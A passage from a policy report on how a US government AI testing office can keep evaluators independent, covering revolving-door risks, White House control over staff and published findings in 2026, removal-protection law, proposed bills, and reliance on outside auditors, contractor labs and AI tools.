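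The SEC result is the better guide when good work is public and builds a reputation. AI companies hire people who are good at breaking models, and an evaluator who publishes a serious flaw has shown that skill. In this kind of work, the more likely problem is that evaluators neglect routine testing, because carefully showing that a model cannot do something attracts less notice than finding a dramatic failure.

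Neither study includes much about the senior officials who choose which models to test. These officials may be the greater risk, because if they decide not to test a model, there is no result to check.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why rules against bribery are a poor remedy. A regulator and a company need no explicit agreement if both can see how the industry has treated regulators who helped it, so there may be no evidence. They also warn that blocking moves between regulators and industry can cause other inefficiencies.

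If evaluators could not join any tested company for a year after leaving government, a senior researcher might have to give up most of a $976,000 pay package, and few would accept a government job on those terms. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not justify restrictions on later jobs, because restrictions could keep talented people away and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

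A narrower rule would bar evaluators from working on a prospective employer's models during their last three months in the job. Even if they did no useful work in that time, the productive share of a two-year stay would fall only from 70 to 60 percent. In practice, they could test other companies' models or train their successors.

An AI testing office cannot rely on statistics alone to catch favoritism. To reliably detect a gap of 8.5 percentage points when the usual rate is 63 percent, an auditor would need around 470 independent decisions in each group, and a small office may take years to complete that many evaluations. The office would do better to assign evaluators to companies at random, log every attempt to elicit a model's capabilities, and, when an evaluator leaves for an AI company, have someone else repeat that evaluator's most recent tests of the company's models.

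When an evaluator leaves to join an AI developer, the office should also replace any secret test questions the evaluator knows, because the developer could use them to prepare its models. Nearly every such move would require this, so frequent moves would leave posts empty and add to the work of building tests.

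## Political control over staff and findings

An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to go easy on its models. Politicians may also prefer certain test results, and they can act more directly, by replacing the head of the testing office or stopping its reports. American officials did both in 2026, for reasons still in dispute.

Such moves can have different explanations. One is patronage, the practice of rewarding supporters with jobs, which the reformers of 1883 attacked. Another is ordinary democratic control, in which leaders who answer to voters choose an office's head and priorities. A third is a conflict-of-interest judgment, which keeps someone away from decisions in which they have a personal stake.

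### The American center since February 2025

On 19 February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The planned cuts targeted employees still on probation. According to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), these included most of the staff of the AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, because it was so new. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

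The institute survived and kept testing models under its new name. The planned cut was not patronage, since no political supporters were waiting for the jobs, and it did not single out AI evaluators. A president may legitimately shrink an agency, but dismissing people because they were hired recently ignores how good they are at their work and harms new offices most.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. He was out after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a public dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic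 Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports a different account from the Commerce Department, that Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork when the department decided to go in another direction.

The department picked Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Patronage is a poor description of the change because Fall, though he had served the same president before, was qualified.

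A conflict of interest could have been a reason to reject Burns. A director who had to stay out of Anthropic's affairs for a year would have struggled to do the job in a spring when the company's Mythos model was the most urgent one to examine. But the department did not give that reason, and Burns's time at OpenAI raised a similar problem that none of these accounts mentions. If the Post is right, the objection was to Anthropic, which the administration disliked. The administration had the authority to choose the head of the office, but rejecting a qualified person over a former employer's quarrel with the government would still have repeated a fault of the spoils system, which put connections before ability. It would also discourage other recruits, because most people who know this work learned it at a handful of companies.

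On 5 May the center announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the main reason the Journal gave was a growing fear that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

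Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had a large role in dealing with dangerous models. But he argued that published evaluations help outside researchers and developers, and that the center had warned American businesses about insecure products in its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". This modest request is hard to dismiss as partisan because Budd belongs to the president's party.

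The halt was not complete. In July NIST's website carried a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The White House had told the center in its AI plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The mixture suggests that officials were deciding case by case what to publish. Readers of the published reports had no way of knowing what was missing.

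Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department had introduced Fall in April simply as the "next Director". Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out. Public evidence does not show which account is true. Paul Christiano, who led the center's work on AI safety, left at about the same time.

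Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run all of NIST. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) records that the Senate had confirmed him to the NIST post in May. He therefore had scientific standing and the legislature's approval, but he did not have time for a second job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

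In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, relaying the story, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. Two former officials then told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News published on 8 November, that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's formal position had not changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

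It is ordinary democratic control for a president to direct part of the executive branch, but informal direction is worrying because it may leave no record. If a White House adviser asks for a change to a report through an official channel rather than in conversation, Congress can later demand the record of the request.

### Which decisions belong to elected leaders

Nobody has shown that a party supporter got a job at the center as a reward, so the hiring rules of 1883 would not have prevented any of these events. Wilson's distinction between politics and administration is more useful here, as long as one applies it to individual decisions rather than whole offices.

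| Decision | Who should make it | Who made it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Evaluators | The center; other agencies, in a classified process, for hacking ability |
| How much danger is too much | Elected leaders, with technical advice | For hacking, the Treasury secretary and two agency directors |
| Whether the model may be released | Elected leaders, under a law | Usually the company, sometimes after pressure from the government |
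| Whether to publish the result | Evaluators, under a rule that leaders set beforehand | White House officials |

If a model broke into three of ten practice networks, the result is three no matter who won the last election. Leaders can reasonably tell evaluators to look at biological weapons before election fraud, and can order a second test if they doubt the first. They should not be able to change a score or make evaluators put less effort into a test.

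In Simon's terms, whether three break-ins are too many is a question of value, and people who answer to voters should settle it. The June order gives this job to the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". All three work for an elected president, so the arrangement passes Wilson's test. But the measurements behind the threshold are classified, so voters will find it hard to hold anyone responsible for setting it too high or too low.

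Blocking a release also involves a tradeoff between public interests, since it may prevent an attack but will certainly harm customers and investors. In 2026 the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline temporarily, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Anthropic decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The center seems to have tested the model days beforehand, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities, but the results had little visible influence on the decision.

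So the right kind of people made that decision, but apparently without giving much weight to the facts. Wilson's distinction protects evaluators from interference, but it doesn't make politicians listen to them. A law could at least require whoever blocks or clears a model to state in writing what the tests found and why the decision followed or departed from those findings.

Publication is the hardest of the four to assign. Publishing a working method of attack could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent, and judging that risk involves values as well as facts. Publication could also reduce the center's access to models. According to NIST (2026), developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. They do so voluntarily, and might stop if they expected the center to publish every detail.

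On the other hand, the leaders who decide whether to publish a result may be the people it would embarrass. A finding that a model can design a pathogen, for example, would embarrass an administration that had just cleared it. Elected leaders should therefore write the publication rule in advance, including what counts as too dangerous to publish, and evaluators should apply it to each case. The June order instead lets the NSA director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. That arrangement suits secret intelligence, but it is a poor general rule for an office whose main product is information.

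### What protects the staff

Career federal employees who have finished probation can still, in principle, lose their jobs only for a cause connected with the efficiency of the service. They can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The rule comes from a 1912 act and the 1978 appeals system. The current administration has attacked it in several ways.

One is to dismiss people before the protection starts. A court found that OPM had wrongfully fired 25,000 probationary workers soon after Trump took office in 2025. The government appealed, arguing that the court had no authority to hear the case and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

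The administration has also claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, lets it dismiss career staff without following the civil service statute. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the claim, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation’s constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In June the full appeals court that reviews most federal employment cases had taken the unusual step of agreeing to hear another challenge to such firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Higher courts will probably settle the question.

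A third route is Schedule Policy/Career, once called Schedule F, a class of career jobs whose holders the government can dismiss almost at will because their work supposedly influences policy. On 3 June 2026, Trump ordered close to 8,000 positions into it (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to carry out the change (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). By August they were advertising more jobs as belonging to the schedule or intended for it. In *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*, Wagner (2026) took these listings as a sign of which posts would be moved next.

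The White House argues that the schedule makes officials more accountable, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. This argument has some merit, because an official who refuses to carry out a lawful policy has no claim to keep influencing it. Trump's order of January 2025 required people in these jobs to carry out the president's policies faithfully, but not to support him personally. That standard is close to Wilson's definition of good behavior.

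The words "influence policy" create a problem for evaluators. Someone who runs a cyberattack test and reports a score is not making policy in any ordinary sense. But the same person may help write guidelines or advise on where to set a threshold, and an agency could use either task to justify reclassifying the whole job. The evaluator would then be in roughly the position of a customs clerk between 1883 and 1897, chosen on merit but easy to dismiss. The examination indirectly protected the clerk by making it harder for a politician to give the job to a supporter. It would protect an evaluator less, because a politician who wants to stop an unwelcome report gains from the dismissal whoever gets the job next.

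### What the Supreme Court decided about agency heads

Since 1935, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for most of these commissions by six votes to three. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom Trump had fired because her service did not fit his priorities.

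In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to exercise it, and that voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can remove them. The majority also doubted that shielding agencies from presidential control produces neutral expertise. In the words of the official summary, freedom from presidential oversight "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance", and it often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress.

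Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling turns the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Her point is particularly strong for testing offices. If Congress orders an honest evaluation and the president fires the person who carried it out honestly, the president is obstructing the law. The majority's reasoning depends on the public knowing what the executive branch has done, but voters who never saw the evaluation cannot punish the president for the firing.

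The decision made no difference to the center's own director, who never had this kind of protection, but it matters for whatever regulator Congress creates next. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court did not settle whether Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and that the ruling may have implications for ordinary civil servants. The Court also did not apply the ruling to the Federal Reserve, and on the same day it voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor Trump wanted to remove, stay in office.

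Another gap could matter for AI because the Court accepted that some offices may have no executive power. An agency exercises that power when it "executes" a law against private parties, for instance by issuing binding rules or suing. The Court cited a passage from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) about work that is essentially investigative and informative. A body that only tested models and published the results would fit that description fairly well, but one that could also block a release would not.

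Congress may therefore have to choose between making an office powerful and insulating it from political control, unless it creates two offices, one to test models and another to act on the results. This split would separate factual findings from value judgments and would also follow the distinction the Court has drawn. But no court has yet ruled on such an arrangement, and a testing office that could force companies to hand over their models might already have too much power to be insulated.

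### Appointment and removal in the bills

The July text of the FRONTIER Act had the clearest appointment clause of the three main bills, but the clause was weak. A single line in the definitions created an under secretary of commerce for AI security, to be appointed by the commerce secretary. The other under secretaries of commerce need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The text required neither for this one, and it set no fixed term or limit on removal. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss them, so a secretary could have replaced this under secretary as quickly as the department replaced Burns.

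Little of the public debate about the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act has been about who could appoint or dismiss the regulators' leaders. The head of either regulator, like the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, would work under a commerce secretary whom the president can fire. The power to block a model is plainly executive, so after *Slaughter* courts would probably strike down a clause in any of the three acts that protected a presidentially appointed head from removal.

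A more useful difference between the bills is who would take the measurements. Under SAFE AI, the secretary who could halt a model would also employ the people testing it. FRONTIER and MONITOR would use private auditors, whom no secretary could fire, but an official who controlled their licenses could still pressure them.

A less ambitious House bill would give the center a basis in law. The House Science Committee's draft (2026) would operate through the under secretary of commerce who oversees standards, a post that now requires Senate confirmation. According to Transformer, the bill would let the center continue roughly its current work, with more stability and a little more money, and would order a study of moving it out of NIST. A statute would prevent a president from using a memo to abolish the office or rewrite its duties, but not from choosing a bad director.

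Congress can do more through Senate confirmation. A hearing on Burns would have forced the administration to state its objection in public, or forced senators to explain why a former Anthropic researcher could be trusted with Anthropic's models. But confirmation causes delay, and the office already went without a permanent head from July into November.

### The case for White House control

The best argument for moving the center closer to the president is that distance left it with little influence. In the decisions about Mythos and Fable, its expertise and formal role counted for little compared with the views of people who had direct access to the president. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That explanation is believable, since by then the Treasury, the NSA, the cyber director, the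 science adviser and Commerce were all involved in testing or deciding on models, and some officials thought the June order duplicated the center's work.

Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence seems likely. But as of early November the center still had only its $10 million appropriation, and the White House cannot provide much more unless Congress approves it or NIST makes cuts elsewhere.

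ABC News reports that critics fear officials could change or play down the center's findings to please AI companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. None of the public accounts shows that anyone changed a result. But with publication halted, outsiders cannot test that fear by comparing what the evaluators found with what the government then did. If the White House wanted closer control for the sake of coordination, it would lose nothing by allowing the reports to be published.

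An administration at odds with a developer might also press auditors to make the developer's models look more dangerous than they are. The reported reason for Burns's removal shows why a company might worry about this. Companies therefore have an interest in findings that politicians cannot influence, even if they would sometimes prefer that nobody saw those findings.

Moving the three senior people would also leave them less time to supervise tests, though each would gain influence over policy. An office with room for about 43 people cannot easily spare three of its leaders, particularly without a permanent director. It would be better to leave the evaluators where they are and send a liaison officer to the White House, with a written rule that the liaison may explain findings but not edit them.

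### The British institute inside a ministry

UK AISI shows that an office can be close to political power and still have influence. It is part of a government department, has no regulatory powers, and no statute guarantees its existence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Transformer nonetheless describes it as more influential than its American counterpart. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American center with none.

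Money, staff and the developers' choice of what to mention explain part of that difference. The British civil service also gives officials a kind of protection that does not depend on distance from ministers. By law, its code must require officials to act with honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and to serve whichever government is in office. Ministers decide policy but do not ordinarily hire and fire the officials who advise them. A British evaluator can therefore brief the prime minister without owing the job to the prime minister's party.

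British ministers have used their control over what the institute studies. When they renamed it in February 2025, they also announced that it would no longer work on bias or disinformation. People who care about those harms had good reason to object, but this was a proper use of democratic control because the government changed the institute's priorities publicly and did not alter any findings.

The British record still gives little reason for confidence. Ministers have no general legal duty to publish the institute's findings, and a minister determined to suppress one could probably do so. The institute may not yet have produced a finding that the government badly wanted to hide.

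### Protecting a finding when the job is not safe

Laws that protect officials from dismissal have proved easy to get around. Federal inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, are meant to be unusually independent, and a president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

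Rules about how an office works are more legally secure than limits on firing its head. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Supreme Court "has never questioned the legitimacy of generally applicable procedural rules" for agencies. Congress may not be able to stop a president from firing the head of a testing office, but it can probably require the office to publish its findings before and after the firing.

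A duty to publish should make disclosure automatic. The office might have to release a report on each tested model within 30 days of the model's release, giving the score, the threshold and the main limits of the test. Details that would help an attacker could go into a classified annex. A named official would have to sign a written reason for withholding anything else, and that reason would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. The office would also publish the number of reports withheld. The June halt could still have happened under this rule, but an official would have had to sign a reason for each missing report and renew it every 90 days.

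Fixing the method beforehand matters just as much, because whoever chooses it can often determine the result. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23 percent for five attempts and 92 percent for fifty. A superior who wants a reassuring report can get one by suggesting that five attempts are enough.

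To prevent this, evaluators could file a dated test plan with an outside body before they start, stating the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rule. Elected leaders would set the danger threshold at the same stage, so that they could not move it once they knew the score. Evaluators should be free to change the plan when they need to, for instance if a tool breaks or the model behaves unexpectedly, as long as they record the change and, where possible, report the result under both the old plan and the new one.

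Finally, the same report should go to the responsible committees of Congress, with the secret annex, on the day it goes to the White House. The rules for inspectors general offer a model. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency head has seven days to pass the report to Congress and may attach comments. An administration that disagreed with an AI evaluation could also add comments, so legislators of both parties would have the finding and the objection together.

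Merit reform also gave federal employees a recourse when other safeguards fail. Roosevelt and Taft had forbidden them to approach Congress on their own, but an act of 1912 gave them the right to petition members of Congress and supply them with information, and that right is still law. Evaluators handling classified results need a secure channel to use it, and an office should tell them on their first day whom they may contact.

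A leader who cannot suppress a test result may still avoid one by not ordering the test. The law should therefore define which models the office has to examine, using a measure such as the computing power used in training or performance on a standard test. It should also require the office to publish a list of any such models it has not examined, with the reasons.

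## Relying on outside auditors, laboratories and AI tools

A law can require the government to examine every powerful model, but an office with room for about 43 people would soon fall behind. Private auditors, a contractor-run laboratory or AI models could do some of the work, but the office would still need its own experts to judge the quality of that work.

| Substitute | Who does the work | Who pays | Who judges it | Likeliest failure |
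|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors | Licensed firms | The developer | The licensing office | Auditors go easy on a paying client |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Staff of a university or nonprofit | The government | The sponsoring agency | The laboratory drifts from its task and the agency cannot tell |
| AI models | Commercial models and a few supervisors | The testing office | Its evaluators | Nobody reads closely enough to catch the errors |

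### Auditors the developer hires

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, set up two outside checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

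The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording first. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

Each applicant for a license would propose its own tests and methods. The government would have to revoke the license if those methods became obsolete, if the verifier lost its independence from the industry, or if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. In that last case, the verifier could keep its license only by showing that it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

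Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it licenses competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law. That is an advantage because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* But the developer picks the verifier, and being lenient is an easy way to win its business. The July text barred payment that depended on the result of the annual audit, but left the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the new under secretary. Neither approach stops a developer from dropping a strict firm when the contract ends.

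The bill's safety standard is also a poor one for a private firm to apply, because the verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a value judgment, and under Wilson's division of labor it belongs to elected leaders. The government should set the limit and have the verifier report whether the model exceeds it.

The July text would have let victims of a catastrophe caused by an approved model sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because few firms could insure themselves against a catastrophe. But under these terms a careless verifier would risk losing almost nothing except its license, so deterring carelessness would depend heavily on the office that can revoke it.

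### The deadline of 31 December

Developers are hiring auditors before any such law exists. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord covering internal controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding".

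The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. That evening the White House posted the resulting commitments on its Rapid Response 47 account on X (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

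Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The commitments are easier to check than they were in September. But Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the accord does not make clear what happens to a company that fails to comply. A company could sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but that hardly leaves time to agree on what the auditor should test.

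The accord also provides no one to license these auditors or check their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but it is the right question. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations had urged the Senate to take the opposite course, with binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

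### Accounting oversight after Enron

American accountants regulated themselves for decades, with discouraging results. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for advice and other services. The big accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report at about the time Enron collapsed.

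In 2002 Congress replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on companies with publicly traded shares, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work.

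Inspectors still find many faults. In 2023, 46 percent of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, usually too little evidence for the auditor's opinion. The figure fell to 39 percent in 2024, and to 20 percent for the four largest American firms. Inspectors look for risky audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But private auditors regularly do inadequate work even though they know that inspectors may read their files.

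Inspection seems to make auditors tougher. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so a 2016 study by the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

The board could hire experienced accountants because Congress put it outside the federal pay system and told it to pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. Its chair earned about $673,000 a year and the other members about $547,000, until the SEC cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent for 2026. The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million, nearly five times the cost of IFP's full AI center, although the board oversees the auditors of thousands of companies.

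High pay did not prevent a serious breach. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG, including some it had hired from the board, obtained secret lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. The firm reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI office that repeats auditors' tests will have to guard its list of the tests it plans to repeat at least as carefully as the test questions.

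The board has also struggled with the size of the largest firms. Andersen collapsed after prosecutors indicted it in 2002, which left four firms able to audit the biggest companies. In 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers attributed this to fear of losing another firm. AI verification could begin with even fewer firms. The July bill at least required Congress's audit agency to report every year on the number and independence of licensed verifiers.

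Congress left companies paying their own auditors, although a committee of the company's board now appoints them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories must hire private environmental auditors, tested changing who pays as well. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to try a different system at a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to recheck some of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

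Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Under the new one, they were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The changes to the audit system were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

A pool like this would be simple to set up for a handful of AI developers. They would pay into it according to a published formula, and the licensing office would assign the verifiers. A developer could fairly object to a verifier that also worked closely with a rival, so the rules could let it reject one verifier if it gave its reasons publicly.

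### Boeing's in-house inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than Congress did with accounting and let manufacturers' own employees approve parts of their aircraft on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and paid the members of an internal unit that gave these approvals. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

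The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the process went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans early on to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot and relied on a single sensor at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the tail surface about four times as far and act at low speeds. The FAA engineers judging its safety did not learn how much it had changed, and the safety assessment they had received described the weaker version. Bad sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

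Pressure on the in-house inspectors was part of the problem. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. But honest inspectors would not have been enough, because the FAA had kept too few specialists to notice what Boeing had left out. After the crashes, an international panel of aviation regulators reached a similar conclusion about the FAA's staffing.

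Delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, since American aviation became extremely safe during decades when the FAA relied on it. The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform but gave the FAA a say in who serves in the in-house units and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

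AI developers change their products much more often than Boeing does. A verifier may assess a model in March, and by May the developer may have trained it further or connected it to new tools. To address this, the July bill required a verifier to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer held, and let the government order a new assessment after a substantial change. Both clauses, like the rules Boeing's regulator had about reporting changes, work only if someone outside the company learns of the change and understands it.

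The internal monitoring teams in the White House accord are more like Boeing's unit than like an outside auditor. They may be valuable, because people inside a company see problems first. A government should treat their reports as information from the developer, not as a substitute for its own check.

### A National AI Laboratory

The government could instead pay for experts employed by an outside organization. Universities, nonprofits and other outside organizations run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for government sponsors. FFRDC staff are not federal employees or subject to federal pay scales. For example, the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

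The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory. It would do basic research on measuring AI models, quickly evaluate new ones, study security flaws and advise on export controls. The department would set the laboratory's goals, and the laboratory would largely decide how to pursue them.

The proposed prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person, a little over half the $350,000 IFP allows for a government evaluator. A laboratory that paid competitive AI salaries could hire far fewer people on the same budget, about 370 at IFP's rate.

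Contractors would pay more than the government does, but federal law limits how much they can charge the government for any one employee's compensation. The cap was about $670,000 in 2025, although agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. The cap is nearly three and a half times the GS-15 ceiling, but about $300,000 less than the senior researcher's package at an AI company.

Setting up an FFRDC usually takes 12 to 18 months from first notice to full operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The sponsor has to publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that no existing body can do the work, choose an operator and sign an agreement that lasts no more than five years before renewal. The Commerce Department's existing center, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from its first notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. If the department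 published its first notice in January 2027, the laboratory might start full work between January and July 2028, by which time developers would have replaced several generations of models.

The Federation acknowledges that some of these centers have drifted into work outside their original mission, and that agencies have renewed contracts without being open about whether they had considered alternatives. It also notes that when the Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories, critics complained of micromanagement and lost flexibility. Some of these problems call for more oversight and others for less. A sponsor that understands the science is probably the best answer to all of them, because it can judge results without approving every step.

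An FFRDC can lose people to industry as well. In 2022 an independent board investigated why the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had missed the launch date for its Psyche asteroid mission. It found that the laboratory had too few experienced staff and was competing with commercial space companies for them. AI companies pay a larger premium than space companies do.

Federal procurement rules also require a sponsor to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work. The Federation of American Scientists says the American testing center would provide that expertise. The laboratory therefore cannot replace the testing center, and the Commerce Department might not meet the requirement if it let the testing center shrink. The laboratory would be most useful for long research projects that a small office always postpones when a new model arrives, such as finding out which tests predict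 real harm.

### AI models as evaluators

A testing office can start using an AI model much sooner than it can hire a person. By late 2026 the best models can finish many programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. The office can use them to build practice networks, write scoring code, try thousands of attacks and review transcripts that its staff would never have time to read.

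A model that could do four-fifths of an evaluation as well as the office's own staff would be very useful, but the remaining fifth would still matter. A model that stops after its first attempt may fail to elicit another model's full ability, and one that summarizes poorly may obscure the one result a minister needs to see. Evaluators could save time by having models build and run the tests, but they should interpret the results themselves.

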